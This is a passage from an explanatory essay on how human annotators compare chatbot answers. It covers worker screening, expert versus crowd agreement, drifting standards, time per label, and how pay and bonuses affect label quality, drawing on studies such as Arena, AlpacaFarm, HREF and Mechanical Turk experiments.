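| Made no more than one mistake against the researchers' ratings | 26 |
| Finished ten longer tasks | 12 |
| Finished the final 30 tasks within a week | 8 |

The study kept 4% of the workers it started with, but only the first two cuts depended on the quality of their ratings. Workers passed the ten longer tasks just by finishing them. A worker can evidently read closely while being tested and stop afterwards, because one of the 12 who finished submitted most of the tasks in less time than it takes to read the articles. Removing that person raised Krippendorff's alpha for the group from 0.396 to 0.454.

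The final task was to rate how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. The eight remaining workers reached an alpha of 0.534. Zhang and colleagues also gave the task to 276 workers who met the entry requirements but had not been screened. These workers reached an alpha of 0.080, close to what random ratings would give. A near-perfect approval record on the marketplace was therefore almost no guarantee of useful ratings. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of screening, because the screened workers had also received training and practice that the others had not.

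Zhang and colleagues then compared the screened workers' ratings with expert ratings on a sample of 50 questions. The correlation was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to show whether the workers were right or wrong. A filter can raise agreement, and therefore alpha, either by removing people who don't read or by keeping people who share a habit, such as rating long summaries highly.

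### What experts catch

Chiang and colleagues tested whether Arena's unpaid visitors vote as experts would. They took random samples of 160 past votes from contests between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models, Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students labeled the same items without knowing which model had written which answer. They were told to check facts carefully with a search engine, which few visitors are likely to do.

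| GPT-4-Turbo against | Visitor and expert 1 | Visitor and expert 2 | Expert 1 and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Visitors agreed with experts 73% to 83% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. According to Chiang and colleagues, experts disagreed mainly because some prompts have no single right answer. They attribute the gap between visitors and experts mostly to visitors' mistakes, including overlooked factual errors.

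The results differed between the two contests, though. Against Llama-2-13B, the experts agreed with each other about 14 points more often than they agreed with the visitors. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the gap was one point, and the second expert agreed with the visitors more often than with the first expert. Each figure has a standard error of about three points at these sample sizes, so the second contest shows no clear expert advantage. The gap may have been larger against Llama-2-13B because it made more of the errors that a search engine exposes.

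The win rates are consistent with visitors missing errors. Experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B on 87% to 89% of items, compared with 81% for visitors. They also judged GPT-3.5-Turbo more harshly. If people who check facts like the weaker model less, some of its answers probably contained errors that the visitors didn't notice.

The same win rates make the agreement figures less impressive. Leaving ties aside, someone who voted for GPT-4-Turbo every time without reading would have matched the experts on about 82% to 89% of items, which is better than the visitors did in any of the four comparisons. The check shows that visitors and experts prefer the same chatbot, which is what matters for a ranking. It is much weaker evidence that a visitor and an expert would vote the same way on a particular item.

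An expert is not always a better judge than the visitor, who knows what the prompt was for. Experts can also disagree with each other more than crowdworkers do. When Zhang and colleagues had three researchers rate how well summaries captured the important points of an article, the pairwise kappa reached only 0.268, compared with 0.55 for the best-matched pair of screened workers.

### The same people, asked in another way

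If disagreement came mostly from settled tastes, people would agree with themselves far more than with each other. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) has data on this. In the study, 33 students on a graduate computer science course labeled 720 pairs of answers in two ways. In one round, they chose the better answer or said that neither was better. In the other, they scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each student's two scores. The same two students labeled each pair in both rounds, at different times and in a different order.

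| Labels compared | Same label | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Two students, both choosing | 59% | 19% |
| Two students, both scoring | 54% | 14% |
| One student, choosing and scoring | 60% | 12% |

When a student labelled the same item twice, the two labels matched 60% of the time, hardly more often than labels from two different students. Some of the mismatches arise because equal scores count as "neither", which doesn't match a label that picked a winner by a small margin. The second column avoids most of this problem by counting only the cases where the two labels picked opposite winners. Students reversed themselves on 12% of items and contradicted each other on 14% to 19%. Lasting differences in taste would explain only the small gap between those figures.

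Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from annotators being inconsistent with themselves. Some of it may be slips, and some may be weak preferences that could go either way on a given day, which a better annotator would have too. The change of format may also have had an effect, since scoring an answer alone draws attention to its faults, while comparing two answers draws attention to their differences. Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect that the two formats measure related but different things.

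They also compared the items with the strongest disagreement in each round, about 10% of the scores and 13% of the comparisons. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means that the same items were disputed in both rounds. Two unrelated sets of about this size would overlap by roughly 0.11 to 0.16. So a few items were hard to agree on in both formats, but most were disputed in only one. A researcher who drops the disputed items after one round should not assume that the rest are uncontroversial.

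Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, so the students had only a loose idea of what to judge. Tighter instructions would presumably help when annotators are unknowingly answering different questions. But UPHELD's annotators had detailed rules for each rating, including a maximum content score for replies wordier than the writer's, and their average kappa was only 0.33.

Annotators sometimes disagree because of how the question is asked. In a pilot, Subasic and colleagues asked which of two replies was more reasonable and found that annotators struggled to rank them consistently. People seemed to treat a reply as either reasonable or not, so forcing them to choose between two reasonable replies added noise that hiring more skilled annotators would not have removed. The researchers switched to a yes-or-no question.

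### Standards that rise over time

Two careful people can also disagree because they judged a year apart. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for this effect in Arena's records. Arena had kept many old models in service, including date-stamped versions that their makers promised not to change. They analyzed about 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of these fixed versions.

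For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from all causes combined. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, going from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

To check whether harder prompts caused the trend, the researchers controlled for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the prompts. The trend fell only to 1.57 points a month, and on easy English prompts it was still 1.30. They could not compare votes on identical prompts because the records contain no prompt text. Changes in who voted do not fully explain the trend either. Among voters who returned over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month, and newcomers who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. The records identify voters by network address, so a "voter" may sometimes be a household or an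 office.

Chen and colleagues conclude that people became pickier as better chatbots appeared. The votes don't show whether people wanted more from an answer or had learned to spot its flaws. If they had learned to spot flaws, some of the earlier, more favorable votes were mistakes, and improving skill explains part of the trend.

The choice between the two answers was much steadier. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often in August as in January, to within about two points. So the drift mainly affects studies that let annotators reject both answers. Two annotators who label the same item a year apart may disagree about whether either answer is acceptable but agree about which is better.

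Screening can't prevent this kind of disagreement, but study design can. The simplest precaution is to collect all the labels within the same few weeks. For studies that run for years, Chen and colleagues propose including some fixed models throughout and measuring the drift from votes on them. When they estimated the monthly drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average trend for 18 models fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The data end in August 2024, so they don't show whether standards kept rising at the same pace with the much stronger models of 2025 and 2026.

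### How much better annotators could remove

Arena's expert check gives a rough estimate of how much annotators' skill reduces disagreement. In the contest with Llama-2-13B, visitors and experts disagreed on about 25% of items, and two experts disagreed on 10%. Replacing the visitor with a second expert who checked facts therefore removed nearly 60% of the disagreement. In the contest with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the same replacement reduced disagreement from about 22% to 21%, which is well within the margin of error.

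| GPT-4-Turbo against | Visitor and expert disagree | Two experts disagree | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 25% | 10% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 22% | 21% | 4% |

These shares come from two experts and two pairs of models, so they are only a guide to the possible range. They also depend on the assumption that expertise removed every disagreement that disappeared, although graduate students at one university may agree partly because they have similar tastes.

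The gain from screening depends on who would otherwise do the work. It can be very large on an open marketplace, where many workers don't read the items, as the rise in alpha from 0.080 to 0.534 suggests. Once those workers are excluded, a stricter test has fewer unreliable annotators to remove. It can still exclude people who miss factual errors, if the test items contain such errors and the researchers have checked the answers. A test based on the researchers' preferences will also remove people who only differ in taste, so agreement among the remaining annotators will overstate agreement among the public.

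MT-Bench's annotators were mostly graduate students too. When two of them each picked a winner, they disagreed on 18% to 19% of items, compared with 10% to 21% for Arena's fact-checking experts. Better annotators would probably have disagreed somewhat less on the math and factual questions, but very little less on the writing prompts.

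## How long annotators spend on each comparison

Annotators can't catch an error in an answer they haven't had time to read. In three studies from 2023 and 2024, they spent between about half a minute and three minutes on each item, but the researchers got these figures in different ways.

AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers were the fastest. AlpacaEval, an automatic chatbot test that grew out of AlpacaFarm, lists their estimated median time as 36,800 seconds per 1,000 labels, or about 37 seconds each.

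Zheng and colleagues paid MT-Bench annotators $20 for judging 20 questions and put the hourly rate at around $35. That implies about 34 minutes of work, or about 103 seconds per question. Annotators voted on both turns of each question, which works out to about 51 seconds per vote.

*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well chatbots follow instructions, reported the longest times. Its annotators spent a mean of about 180 seconds on each label, with a standard deviation of 79 seconds.

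| Study | Time per label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 37 seconds | Estimated median |
| MT-Bench | about 51 seconds (103 per two-turn question) | Worked out from pay |
| HREF | 180 seconds | Mean |

### What the recorded times include

A timer on a web page usually runs from the moment an annotator opens an item until they submit a label, including any time they spend on the phone or working in another tab. Suppose an annotator labels nine items in 40 seconds each and takes 20 minutes on the tenth because they stop for lunch. Their mean time per item is 156 seconds, and their median is 40 seconds.

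Annotators' breaks can reverse a comparison of response times. In *CREMD* (2026), people labeled the emotions of dogs in videos that lasted 16 seconds on average. Without sound or context, the median response time was 13 seconds and the mean was 75. With context added, the mean fell to 49 seconds while the median rose to 14. The researchers took the lower mean as a sign that context helped people decide faster. But they thought breaks had probably caused the very long times, so the mean may have fallen only because fewer people took breaks.

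HREF's 180 seconds is about five times AlpacaFarm's 37, but again one is a mean and the other a median. AlpacaEval lists a cost of $300 per 1,000 labels at $21 an hour, which implies a mean of about 51 seconds per label. On that basis, HREF's annotators took three and a half times as long.

Long breaks probably don't explain HREF's high mean. In the lunch example, the standard deviation is about 350 seconds, far more than HREF's 79. This reasoning fails if the 79 seconds is the standard deviation of annotators' average times, because averaging would hide an occasional break.

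Some studies time a batch of items instead of each one. In *PRD* (2023), annotators compared chatbot answers and wrote explanations in tasks that took 6 to 10 minutes. They could save unfinished work and return to it, so a timer running from the first visit to the final submission would count the time between visits as work. Even an accurate total can't show whether someone read the first pair carefully and rushed the rest. The MT-Bench figure has the same limitation. It also includes the time annotators spent reading and responding to GPT-4's reasons, which they had to do when their vote differed from GPT-4's.

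### Is there time to read both answers?

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, measured how annotators read. They recruited 300 people on Prolific and had three of them label each of 1,000 comparison items. The text was blurred until the annotator moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could record which words each person looked at and for how long.

The preferred answers averaged 142 words, the rejected answers 130 and the prompts 84. Annotators who agreed with each other spent an average of 315 milliseconds per word on the answers (about 190 words a minute), and those who disagreed spent 338 (about 178 words a minute). At these speeds, reading every word of two average answers would take 86 to 92 seconds, or about two minutes with the prompt.

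People probably read faster on an ordinary page, since several participants in a pilot complained that the mouse slowed them down. The table below therefore also shows how much they could read at twice the speed.

| Study | Time per label | Words at 190 a minute | Words at 380 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 37 seconds | 117 | 234 |
| MT-Bench | 51 seconds | 163 | 326 |
| HREF | 180 seconds | 570 | 1,140 |

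The average item in the mouse-tracking study had 356 words. At either reading speed, an annotator would not finish it in 37 seconds, but with 180 seconds would have at least a minute left for thinking or checking.

AlpacaFarm's items may have been much shorter, though. The project followed an earlier one called Alpaca, and according to Zheng and colleagues, the answers in Alpaca's training data averaged 65 tokens, or roughly 50 words. Reading two answers of that length at the slower speed would take about 32 seconds, which would leave an annotator only about 5 of the 37 seconds to check them.

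Annotators also don't read every word. In the study by de Langis and colleagues, they paused on only 57% to 58% of the words. Some of the others were words like "a" and "the", which readers take in almost without stopping. But annotators also skipped more as an answer went on, especially in the answer they rejected. Those who disagreed had read about the same share of the text as those who agreed, so skipping did not visibly reduce agreement. It could still reduce accuracy. For example, three annotators who all skip the last line of an answer could miss a wrong total there and agree on the wrong choice.

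### What a hurried annotator can judge

A quick look is enough to see that one answer is longer, has a list or sounds rude, and may be enough to see that it is in the wrong language or ignores the request. Checking whether a statement is true takes longer. *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023) timed people as they rated chatbots' answers about climate change. Raters generally spent more time on accuracy and related qualities than on presentation, even though they rated presentation first. The times include some writing, because raters who gave a low score also had to identify the problem.

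An example from Zheng and colleagues shows how a hurried reader can go wrong. The problem is to find how many integers satisfy |*x* + 5| < 10. One chatbot correctly answers 19 in a single sentence. The other works through two cases and correctly finds that the integers run from −14 to 4, but miscounts them as 20. The short answer looks like a guess beside the full derivation, and the reader has to count the integers to find the mistake. GPT-4, acting as a judge, chose the longer answer and repeated its error.

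Code is hard to judge by reading alone, since a neat program may fail when run. Checking a factual claim often requires a search, and an answer about tax law may contain a dozen such claims. An annotator who doesn't have time to check can only go by how trustworthy the answer sounds, which is a poor guide because chatbots can sound confident when they are wrong. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive the answers were and found that an assertive tone strongly biased people's judgments of whether the answers were factually correct.

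AlpacaEval warns that crowdworkers often favor style over factuality. It also tested a rule that always picks the longer answer. The rule matched the majority of AlpacaFarm's annotators 62.2% of the time, while an individual annotator matched the majority of the others 65.7% of the time. Someone could therefore have agreed with the majority almost as often as a typical annotator without reading either answer. This does not show that annotators were judging by length, because the longer answers may have been better.

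### HREF took longer for similar agreement

For HREF, Lyu and colleagues wanted human labels on a wider range of tasks than earlier studies had covered, so they collected 438 instructions in 11 categories, including brainstorming, rewriting, summarizing and reasoning about tables of numbers. For each instruction, they took answers from four models out of a pool of 32 and paired each one with Llama 3.1 405B's answer, which produced 1,752 items. Two of the four answers were longer than Llama's and two were shorter, so that length would not give away the winner.

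Lyu and colleagues hired 16 annotators from Prolific, all native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree and an approval rating above 99%. To select them, they gave 50 candidates a test of ten items in which the two answers were easy to tell apart, and required at least nine correct choices.

The instructions told annotators to expect to spend less than a minute on short items and five to ten minutes on long ones. They also asked annotators not to rush and explained that pay depended on time, not on the number of items. Four annotators labeled each item and could call a tie, which they did 4.9% of the time. At three minutes each, the 7,008 labels come to about 350 hours of work, or 22 hours per annotator.

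Leave-one-out agreement in HREF was 67.0%, close to AlpacaFarm's 65.7%. Agreement varied so much between HREF's tasks that this comparison can't show that the extra two minutes had almost no effect.

| Task in HREF | Leave-one-out agreement |
|---|---|
| Reasoning about numerical data | 74.3% |
| Extracting information from a text | 73.8% |
| Answering a question from a supplied text | 71.9% |
| Creative and other writing | 66.3% |
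| Summarizing | 63.4% |
| Brainstorming | 62.6% |
| Answering a question without a supplied text | 59.5% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 15 points, more than ten times the gap between the two studies. A different mix of tasks could therefore have put HREF well above or well below AlpacaFarm. Lyu and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on open tasks to people weighing content, detail and tone differently. Access to the facts may also matter, because annotators can look up the answer when the prompt includes the relevant text but otherwise need to know it or search for it.

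HREF's items probably also took longer to read, since some included several documents or a table. Its annotators may have needed three minutes to agree as often as AlpacaFarm's did in 37 seconds on short answers. But HREF's pool of models included some very weak ones, whose answers should have been easy to reject.

The two percentages are slightly different measures because HREF's annotators could choose a tie. AlpacaFarm's annotators had to choose a winner, so a random guess would match the majority half the time. In HREF, a random choice between the two answers matched the majority 48.2% of the time, because the majority sometimes chose a tie. This difference is too small to change the comparison much.

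In HREF, always choosing the longer answer matched the majority's choice 43.1% of the time, and always choosing the shorter one matched it 53.2% of the time. The annotators beat the better of these two rules by 14 points, compared with 3.5 points in AlpacaFarm, so HREF's annotators must have agreed on something other than length. Careful reading is a likely explanation, but the researchers also selected answers by length, which would have made both rules less accurate however long annotators spent on each comparison.

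Neither study gave different annotators different amounts of time for the same items. An experiment could do this by randomly assigning annotators to a 30-second limit, a three-minute minimum or no restriction. It should include items with a known correct answer, because agreement alone could be misleading. If hurried annotators all miss the same confidently stated error, they will agree with each other more than careful annotators do when only some of them notice it.

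### Why a fast choice is hard to interpret

People usually take longer to choose between two options that they like about equally. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) uses a mathematical model that assumes people take longer to decide the closer two options are in value. If this held for chatbot comparisons, researchers could use the time one annotator spent on an item to estimate whether annotators would disagree about it, without paying for more of them.

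*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) offers some support for this from another kind of choice. It presented people with the same moral dilemmas repeatedly. People took significantly longer on the controversial dilemmas when their answer differed from their usual one. The paper found no evidence that people were inconsistent because they had spent too little time. In one of its two studies, people who took longer were slightly less consistent.

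The pattern is weak when people compare chatbots. de Langis and colleagues found that annotators who disagreed read about 7% more slowly, or only six seconds over two average answers, which is far too little to identify a contested item from one person's time. Extra time is also hard to interpret. Annotators who returned to something they had already read, perhaps out of care, were more likely to agree with others, but those who went back and forth between the two answers, perhaps out of doubt, were more likely to disagree.

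Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, looked for the pattern in MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparison items with four labels each. They measured correlation on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. A typical annotator spent longer on longer texts (a correlation of 0.47), but the time spent was almost unrelated to consensus among annotators (−0.08, or −0.05 when comparing texts of similar length).

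They also tried using the times to train a reward model, a program that learns to predict which answer people prefer, by treating faster choices as stronger preferences. It predicted 72.4% of the majority labels on new items, compared with 72.2% when they assigned the strengths at random. When they used agreement between annotators to measure strength, accuracy on a separate standard test rose by three points over ordinary training. Information about preference strength can therefore help, but MultiPref's response times didn't provide it.

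One likely reason is that the timer kept running while MultiPref's annotators answered further questions, such as how strong their preference was and why. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that a simple choice between two buttons might give a clearer signal.

An annotator may choose quickly because one answer is obviously better, in which case others will probably agree, or because they aren't reading, in which case others will agree less often. These effects can cancel out when researchers pool everyone's labels. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that some consistently fast annotators gave poor labels, which the reward model would have treated as strong preferences. Comparing annotators only with themselves should remove that problem, but it barely improved the correlation.

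### Filtering out fast annotators

A fixed minimum time is a crude filter. Six seconds is enough to compare two one-sentence answers about the capital of Australia, but not two versions of the rent email. A filter should at least account for the length of the text, and preferably also for the annotator's usual pace and how long others took on the same item. Even then, it can flag someone who reasonably rejected a very long answer after one line because it was in the wrong language.

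Mistaken exclusions also change the results. Labels on easy items tend to be among the fastest, so removing the fastest labels may remove many of the clearest wins. The remaining items would be closer contests, which could lower both agreement and the better chatbot's win rate.

de Langis and colleagues filtered by how much people had read instead of how long they took. They removed cases in which an annotator had looked at less than 10% of the words, which was 1.9% of the total. This is better evidence of inattention than a short time, but it requires software that tracks reading.

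When annotators have to write explanations, researchers can check their typing speed. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) flagged participants who produced more than 4.3 characters per second, including the time they spent reading the questions. Many had just worked quickly and written short answers. Others had submitted text that looked AI-written, with oddly structured paragraphs and little variation between questions. The researchers could only tell the two groups apart by reading the answers.

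Speed is more useful for deciding whose work to inspect than whose work to delete. Repeated fast labels, like those from the overly fast worker in the 2022 summary-rating study, are much stronger evidence of carelessness than one fast label. Speed filters also miss careless annotators who leave the page open for a minute before clicking.

### Help with checking

Researchers can make checking faster instead of giving annotators more time. With a reference solution showing that the answer is 19, annotators can check responses to the integer problem in seconds. This only works when someone has already established the right answer.

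An LLM can point out possible problems in any answer, but annotators may simply defer to it. When GPT-4's choice differed from that of an MT-Bench annotator, Zheng and colleagues showed the annotator GPT-4's reasoning. Annotators considered it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some had presumably missed an error that GPT-4 found. Others may have had only a slight preference or been swayed by a fluent argument.

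*Soda-Eval* (2024) tested a similar aid for rating replies in a dialogue. Annotators first rated replies on their own, then saw a list of issues that GPT-4 had detected and could revise their ratings. The revised ratings were closer to the model's, and annotators agreed with each other more, though some changed their ratings much more than others.

If annotators followed GPT-4's advice, agreement would rise whether or not the advice was right. To find out whether such an aid improves accuracy, researchers would need to use answers with known errors and sometimes show annotators a false warning. If annotators accepted the false warnings as readily as the true ones, the aid would be replacing their judgment with the model's.

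## What annotators are paid, and whether pay improves labels

Annotators need time to check an answer, and in a paid study the researchers have to pay for that time. Researchers have paid annotators from $12 to $35 an hour to compare chatbots, while Arena's visitors are unpaid.

Dubois and colleagues paid AlpacaFarm's annotators a median of $21 an hour. Lyu and colleagues paid HREF's annotators $16, and Shoaeinaeini and colleagues paid $12 for comparing hotel and restaurant bookings. MT-Bench's annotators earned $1 per question, or about 50 cents for each of its two votes.

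| Study | Form of pay | Hourly rate | Cost per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Fixed price per question | about $35 | about $0.50 |
| AlpacaFarm | Fixed price per item | $21 (median) | $0.30 |
| HREF | By time | $16 | about $0.80 |
| Shoaeinaeini and colleagues | Stated as an hourly rate | $12 | $0.20 per minute spent |
| Arena | Unpaid | – | – |

HREF paid one of the lower hourly rates, but its labels were the most expensive because its annotators took about three minutes over each one. With four labels per item, each item cost about $3.20, and the whole set of 7,008 labels cost about $5,600. At AlpacaFarm's price per label, the same set would have cost about $2,100.

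Arena rewards its visitors with free use of the chatbots and two answers to their own question. This gives them a reason to read the answers, but not to spend ten minutes checking the one they like less.

The table can't show whether higher pay produces better labels, because the studies also differed in their items, instructions and entry tests.

### Where AlpacaFarm's 30 cents went

AlpacaFarm's figures don't fit together at first sight. Someone who earns 30 cents every 37 seconds makes about $29 an hour, not $21.

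The annotators' instructions listed pay of 25 cents per pair, or $3.75 for a batch of 15. At 37 seconds per pair, that comes to about $24 an hour. The researchers paid 30 cents per pair, since evaluating one chatbot on 805 instructions cost them $242. The extra five cents is 20% of the annotators' pay, which would be consistent with a marketplace fee.

At 25 cents a pair, a median of 37 seconds per pair would mean $24 an hour, but the median pay of $21 an hour implies about 43 seconds. The two medians probably cover different things. One may cover people and the other items, or only one may include time spent on the guidelines. If both covered the same people and the same time, they would agree, because the annotator with the median speed would also have the median hourly earnings. AlpacaEval also describes its 37 seconds as an estimate. If workers received 25 cents a pair, the mean of 51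 seconds inferred earlier from the $300 price is too high, and 43 is a better guess.

Dubois and colleagues planned to pay about $15 an hour and expected each pair of responses to take no more than a minute. The annotators worked faster, so they earned about 40% more than planned.

### What each form of pay encourages

Annotators who are paid a fixed price per item earn more by working faster. At 25 cents a pair, an annotator who takes a minute per pair earns $15 an hour, one who takes 37 seconds earns $24, and one who takes 20 seconds earns $45. If the first annotator spends two extra minutes looking up a doubtful claim, they lose 50 cents in pay.

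Paying per item works well when a bad job is easy to spot. Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, cite a windshield-fitting company whose productivity rose 44% after it switched from hourly wages to pay per windshield. The company also had a policy that discouraged shoddy work, which is easy to spot when a customer comes back with a leaking windshield. Careless preference labels are harder to spot because they look the same as careful ones.

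Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, as Lyu and colleagues told HREF's annotators. But it also tempts annotators to leave the page open and do nothing. Employers usually respond by setting a time limit, and if they don't pay for time beyond it, hourly pay becomes a fixed price per item again.

Mao and colleagues tested different forms of pay on an astronomy task. Volunteers on the Planet Hunters website look at graphs of a star's brightness and mark the small dips that occur when a planet passes in front of the star. The researchers gave the same kind of task to Mechanical Turk workers, using 250 graphs with simulated dips and 750 without any, so they knew the right answers. They paid workers by the graph, by the mark or by time, and showed them their earnings as they worked.

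Each payment scheme needed its own safeguard. Workers had to spend at least five seconds on each graph, so those paid by the graph couldn't click straight through. They could make at most eight marks per graph, which limited what those paid by the mark could earn from false marks. Sessions ended after three minutes without activity, which limited how long those paid by time could earn money while idle.

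The payment schemes cost about the same overall but led to significant differences in accuracy and time spent. With a suitable scheme, paid workers were about as accurate as the Planet Hunters volunteers and possibly faster. So unpaid work isn't necessarily worse than paid work, although Planet Hunters attracts people who care about finding planets, while a visitor to Arena may just want help writing an email.

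A third option is a bonus for good work. This is easy to arrange when the right answer is known, but a preference has no right answer, so the obvious substitute is to pay annotators for matching each other. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the long rent email and everyone can guess that most people will. If the others answer honestly, an annotator who prefers the short one has a 30% chance of matching a randomly chosen colleague by saying so, and a 70% chance by choosing the long one. Two annotators agree 58% of the time when everyone answers honestly. If they all choose the email they expect others to choose, they could agree every time, and the data would not show that 30% preferred the short email.

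A bonus for matching also gives annotators less reason to read the responses. On AlpacaFarm's items, someone who always chose the longer answer would have earned the bonus almost as often as a typical annotator.

### Experiments that varied the amount

In the best-known early experiment, Mason and Watts (2009) offered Mechanical Turk workers different fixed prices per task and let them decide how many to do. Higher pay led workers to do more tasks but not to do them better. Mason and Watts suggested that higher pay had changed what workers thought their effort was worth, so those who earned more felt no more generously paid than the others. The form of payment mattered more, as workers put in more effort when they had to finish a whole bundle of tasks to get paid than when they earned money for each one.

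Rogstadius and colleagues (2011) also found that higher pay increased the amount of work people did but not its quality, according to Mao and colleagues. More work per person isn't always an advantage for a researcher, because the same 1,000 labels then come from fewer people, and each person's habits and tastes affect the results more.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that money can improve quality. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words in which they had planted 20 spelling errors. Every worker accepted the same 50-cent offer before learning of any bonus, so the bonus could not influence who took the job. The researchers then randomly assigned the workers to six groups.

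One third of the workers heard nothing about a bonus. Another third learned they would get an extra dollar whatever they did. The rest would get the dollar only if they found at least 75% of the errors that other workers had found. Half of the workers in each third were also promised their 50 cents if they found a single error, which was easy because the first one was near the top.

| Change | Effect on errors found, out of 20 |
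|---|---|
| Adding a $1 bonus for good work | +1.3 |
| Adding an unconditional $1 | +1.3 |
| Guaranteeing the base pay, with no bonus | −1.5 |
| Guaranteeing the base pay, with an unconditional $1 | −1.3 |

The first two rows compare workers who had no guarantee. Tripling their pay from $0.50 to $1.50 led them to find 1.3 more of the 20 errors, a small improvement for the money. The evidence is fairly weak, with one-sided *p*-values of 0.042 for the conditional bonus and 0.036 for the unconditional dollar. The conditional bonus was better value because only workers who reached the target received it.

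Guaranteeing the base pay reduced quality by about as much as the extra dollar raised it. Ho and colleagues think this is because workers on Mechanical Turk always expect that bad work may go unpaid. A requester who rejects a task keeps the money, and the rejection lowers the worker's approval rating. Many studies admit only workers with a rating of 99% or more. A worker with 1,000 completed tasks falls below that at the eleventh rejection, and could lose far more than 50 cents in future earnings.

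The same fear could explain why an unconditional dollar helped. Workers didn't know how many errors they had to find to avoid rejection, so a larger payment gave them more reason to keep looking. Ho and colleagues use this to reconcile their result with those of earlier experiments, where the task was so easy that people did it well for low pay, or the instructions had already given them an idea of how much work was enough.

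In a comparison study, annotators who fear that their work will be rejected have to guess what the researchers will count as bad work. If they suspect that disagreeing with other annotators counts, even a fixed payment encourages them to match the others, as a bonus for matching would. AlpacaFarm's annotators had some reason to worry, since the researchers dropped one of them for matching GPT-4 only half the time. Telling annotators that they won't lose money for an unusual preference should make their labels more honest, but the experiment suggests that guaranteeing payment for all work would also make some of them read less carefully. A safer promise would guarantee payment when annotators disagree on matters of taste, but not when they fail control items with one plainly bad answer.

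### Why some bonuses fail

Small bonuses often don't improve people's work. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 ways of motivating Mechanical Turk workers, using money, social appeals or both. The performance bonuses were only three cents on top of 30 cents, and Ho and colleagues point out that most of them made little difference. They also cite a study in which students offered a very small bonus for correct answers to IQ questions did worse than students offered no bonus, perhaps because the bonus made them think of the test as badly paid work.

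Two of the 14 schemes stood out, with workers averaging almost half a correct answer more than the control group's 2.08, according to the researchers' summary quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). One took money away from workers who disagreed with others. The other used the "Bayesian Truth Serum", a scoring method that asks people for their own answer and a prediction of what others will answer, then rewards answers that are more common than predicted.

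Both schemes make workers think about what others will say. The experiment measured correct answers, and other people's choices are a useful guide when a question has a correct answer. On the rent email, the penalty for disagreeing would push annotators toward the popular choice. The truth serum is more promising for preferences because a minority can still score well. If annotators predict that 15% will choose the short email and 30% do, the short email is the surprisingly common answer. But annotators would have to spend time making a prediction for every item and trust a formula that most of them won't understand.

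Ho and colleagues also tested bonuses on four tasks to find out when they work. Bonuses improved results only on "effort-responsive" tasks, where people who spent longer did better work. The researchers advise checking for this relationship before paying bonuses. Camerer and Hogarth's older review of 74 laboratory studies similarly found that performance pay helps where extra effort helps, as in memory tests and clerical work.

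By that standard, higher pay should improve labels on only some comparison items. Counting the integers that satisfy |*x* + 5| < 10 is effort-responsive, because an annotator who counts them will find the mistake in the longer answer. Looking up a claim about tax law is also effort-responsive, but choosing between two polite emails is not, once the annotator has read them both. If most disagreement comes from taste or near-equal answers, that would also help explain why time and agreement were almost unrelated in MultiPref.

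Better pay should therefore raise accuracy on factual, mathematical and coding items more than it raises overall agreement. A researcher who doubled pay and measured only average agreement could easily conclude that the extra money was wasted.

### Who takes the work

Ho and colleagues kept the advertised pay constant, but in an ordinary study annotators see the pay before deciding whether to take the job. Mao and colleagues note that Mechanical Turk workers organize among themselves to find the best-paying and most interesting tasks. A well-paid study will therefore fill quickly with people who spend a lot of time watching for such tasks. They may be good at following instructions, but they aren't a random sample of chatbot users.

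It is less clear whether higher pay attracts better workers. Ho and colleagues also told some workers about the extra money before they accepted the task and others afterwards, and found no difference in quality. They were testing whether a pleasant surprise had made people work harder, but if higher pay had attracted noticeably better proofreaders, the early announcement should have given better results.

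Pay also affects when people stop, but many workers in the planet experiment said they quit because they worried about the quality of their work, even though their pay didn't depend on it. The annotators who leave a study early may therefore be the conscientious ones, which would leave more of the labeling to people who worry less. Clearly stating what counts as acceptable work might keep some of the conscientious annotators from leaving.

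### Working conditions in 2025 and 2026

The companies that supply AI developers with labels employ far more annotators than academic studies do. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union of Alphabet workers and a campaign group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The workers' jobs included rating search results, writing and grading chatbot answers, and checking content for safety. The survey circulated on social media and through workers' networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer, and its percentages may not hold for the industry as a whole.

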